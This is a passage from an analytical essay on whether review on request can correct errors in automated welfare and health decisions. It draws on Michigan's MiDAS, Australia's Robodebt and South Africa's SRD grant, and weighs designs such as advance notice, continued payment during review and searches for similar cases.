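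People who appeal often have stronger cases than those who don't, because they are confident, have kept the right documents or have found someone to help them. An appeal can also succeed because of evidence that did not exist at the time of the decision, or because the agency decides that a small case is not worth defending. All of these raise the success rate of appeals without showing how many people who didn't appeal were wrongly judged. Open Minds gives MiDAS an error rate of 92% because only 8% of appeals confirmed fraud. This happens to be close to the 93% that the state later found, but it could have been very different if other people had appealed.

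A low success rate is just as hard to interpret. Howson and colleagues judged that about 76% of the people they surveyed met the conditions for the grant in an average month. That figure can't be treated as a national error rate, because the survey covered only people who had missed a payment, relied on self-reported income, and reached some respondents through campaign groups. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case. But according to Twala's judgment, a university research unit had earlier estimated that about 35% of eligible applicants were wrongly rejected. Even if the true figure were half that, a 1% success rate on appeal would be far too low to correct most of the mistakes.

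The number of appeals can also be misleading. If the government processes 15 million applications a month, approves about 8 million and receives a million appeals, then applicants appeal about one refusal in seven. Those who don't appeal may include people who accept the decision and people who have given up. Survey respondents were less likely to appeal if they had poor internet access, had applied on someone else's phone or had less education. Some told interviewers that they had heard appeals change nothing. John Mokoele, the official in charge of these appeals, told The Citizen that most appellants now realise an appeal may not help. If the number of appeals falls for that reason, the agency may see this as a sign that its decisions have improved.

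### People with nothing to contest

Someone whose benefit stops has a decision to object to, and usually notices the missing money even if the letter never arrives. A patient whom a model fails to flag for preventive care notices no change and may never learn that the model exists. In the four-step calculation, such a patient's chance of learning about the decision is close to zero, so reviews that patients must request can correct hardly any of these mistakes.

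An appeals process, however good, also can't help people who never apply for a benefit, because they have no refusal to appeal. Among Howson and colleagues' respondents who had never received the grant, a quarter had not applied for it, and about 70% of those non-applicants were eligible in an average month. Some did not know how to apply, and others had no device to apply with.

A health service could tell everyone on its register that it uses a model and let them ask for an assessment, as Allegheny County lets families phone the Hello Baby support line whatever their score. This would help people who already suspect they need care, but it would do less for someone with an undiagnosed illness and no symptoms, because only the service's own checks are likely to find them.

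### The case for waiting until someone objects

South Africa also provides the best argument for automation with review on request. The grant began in May 2020, when lockdowns had left millions without an income. Howson and colleagues cite early estimates that it kept 2 million to 2.8 million people out of food poverty during the lockdown. Caseworkers could not have interviewed every applicant in time. The government's lawyer told the appeal court that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month. That is hard to dispute, because about 42,000 reviewers would be needed to spend 20 minutes on each application.

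The Treasury also argued in the High Court that no other method could prove income as reliably as the bank check, and that public money needs protection from fraud. Twala agreed that safeguards are necessary but found this one unreasonable. The government could keep most of the check's speed by automating approvals and letting applicants explain a deposit before it refuses them. It would still have to pay for people to read the explanations, and for the extra grants. The Treasury estimated that a narrower definition of income, excluding gifts and other one-off payments, would cost up to R60 billion a year.

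Review on request also gives weight to people's own explanations. A reviewer might not be able to tell from a bank statement that a deposit was payment for a mother's sewing, but the account holder could easily explain it. If reviewers see only people who object, they spend their time on cases where someone has something to add. But this is an advantage only if the rules allow new evidence.

EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, objects that regulators underestimate how hard it is for people to fight a wrong decision. People have to find the right process, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. Some losses are permanent, as when an employer gives the job to someone else. On this view, review on request moves part of the work from the agency's staff to the public. In the invented agency, if each of the 500 objections takes the person making it four hours, the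 public spends 2,000 hours that do not appear in the agency's budget.

This is a good reason to use the approach mainly for decisions that the agency can fully reverse and that do little harm in the meantime. Wrongly delaying a parking permit fits that description better than wrongly stopping someone's income.

### Designs that catch more mistakes

An agency can warn people before a decision takes effect. Someone who gets three weeks' notice can send a payslip before losing any money. If the invented agency pays each person £400 a month, giving everyone three weeks' notice would mean paying about £2.5 million to the 9,000 people who were not entitled to it. The agency might recover some of this, but chasing it would also cause hardship.

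It would be cheaper to stop payments at once and restore them as soon as someone objects. If reviews take two months, the agency would pay £97,600 to the 122 people whose payments it had been right to stop, and the other 378 would not have to go without the £302,400 they were entitled to. But people would have more reason to object if doing so restored their payments. If another 1,000 people who were not entitled to payments objected, the agency would pay them £800,000 and reviewers would spend another 1,000 hours on their cases. Faster reviews would reduce the amount paid to people who were not entitled to it, so an agency that wants to keep paying people during a review has a good reason to employ enough reviewers.

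Neither design helps people who never reply. An agency that treats silence as agreement repeats part of what went wrong with Robodebt. Before it stops the main income of someone who has not replied, it could have staff try to contact them, using some of the time it saves by reviewing cases only on request.

Clearer explanations would help more people understand what to contest. The Robodebt inquiry recommended that departments using automated decisions explain the process in plain language, provide a clear path to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Someone who needs to know which deposit counted against them also needs more detail than a general description on a website. The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside adviser to the court in the South African appeal, argued that people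 refused essential support should get individual reasons they can understand.

People without a smartphone also need a way to object in person. South Africa's government told the court that kiosks at SASSA offices now help applicants, but the applicants' lawyer said only some offices had them. The judges questioned whether these measures were enough, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

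The most valuable change may be to look for similar cases whenever an objection succeeds. In Michigan, wage averaging accounted for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals. If the agency had searched for every case with averaged wages after the first few successful appeals, it could have found the people affected whether or not they had received a notice. This would require reviewers to record why each decision was wrong.

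Agencies may resist searching for similar cases, because refunding one person is much cheaper than refunding thousands. A law could require the search after a tribunal rejects a method, which would have stopped officials from raising more Robodebt debts while repeatedly losing the same argument. Agencies also have to make sure that a faulty rule does not return. SASSA agreed to reconsider the bank check after it caused a sharp rise in refusals, but regulations in 2022 made the check decisive whenever it conflicted with the government's databases.
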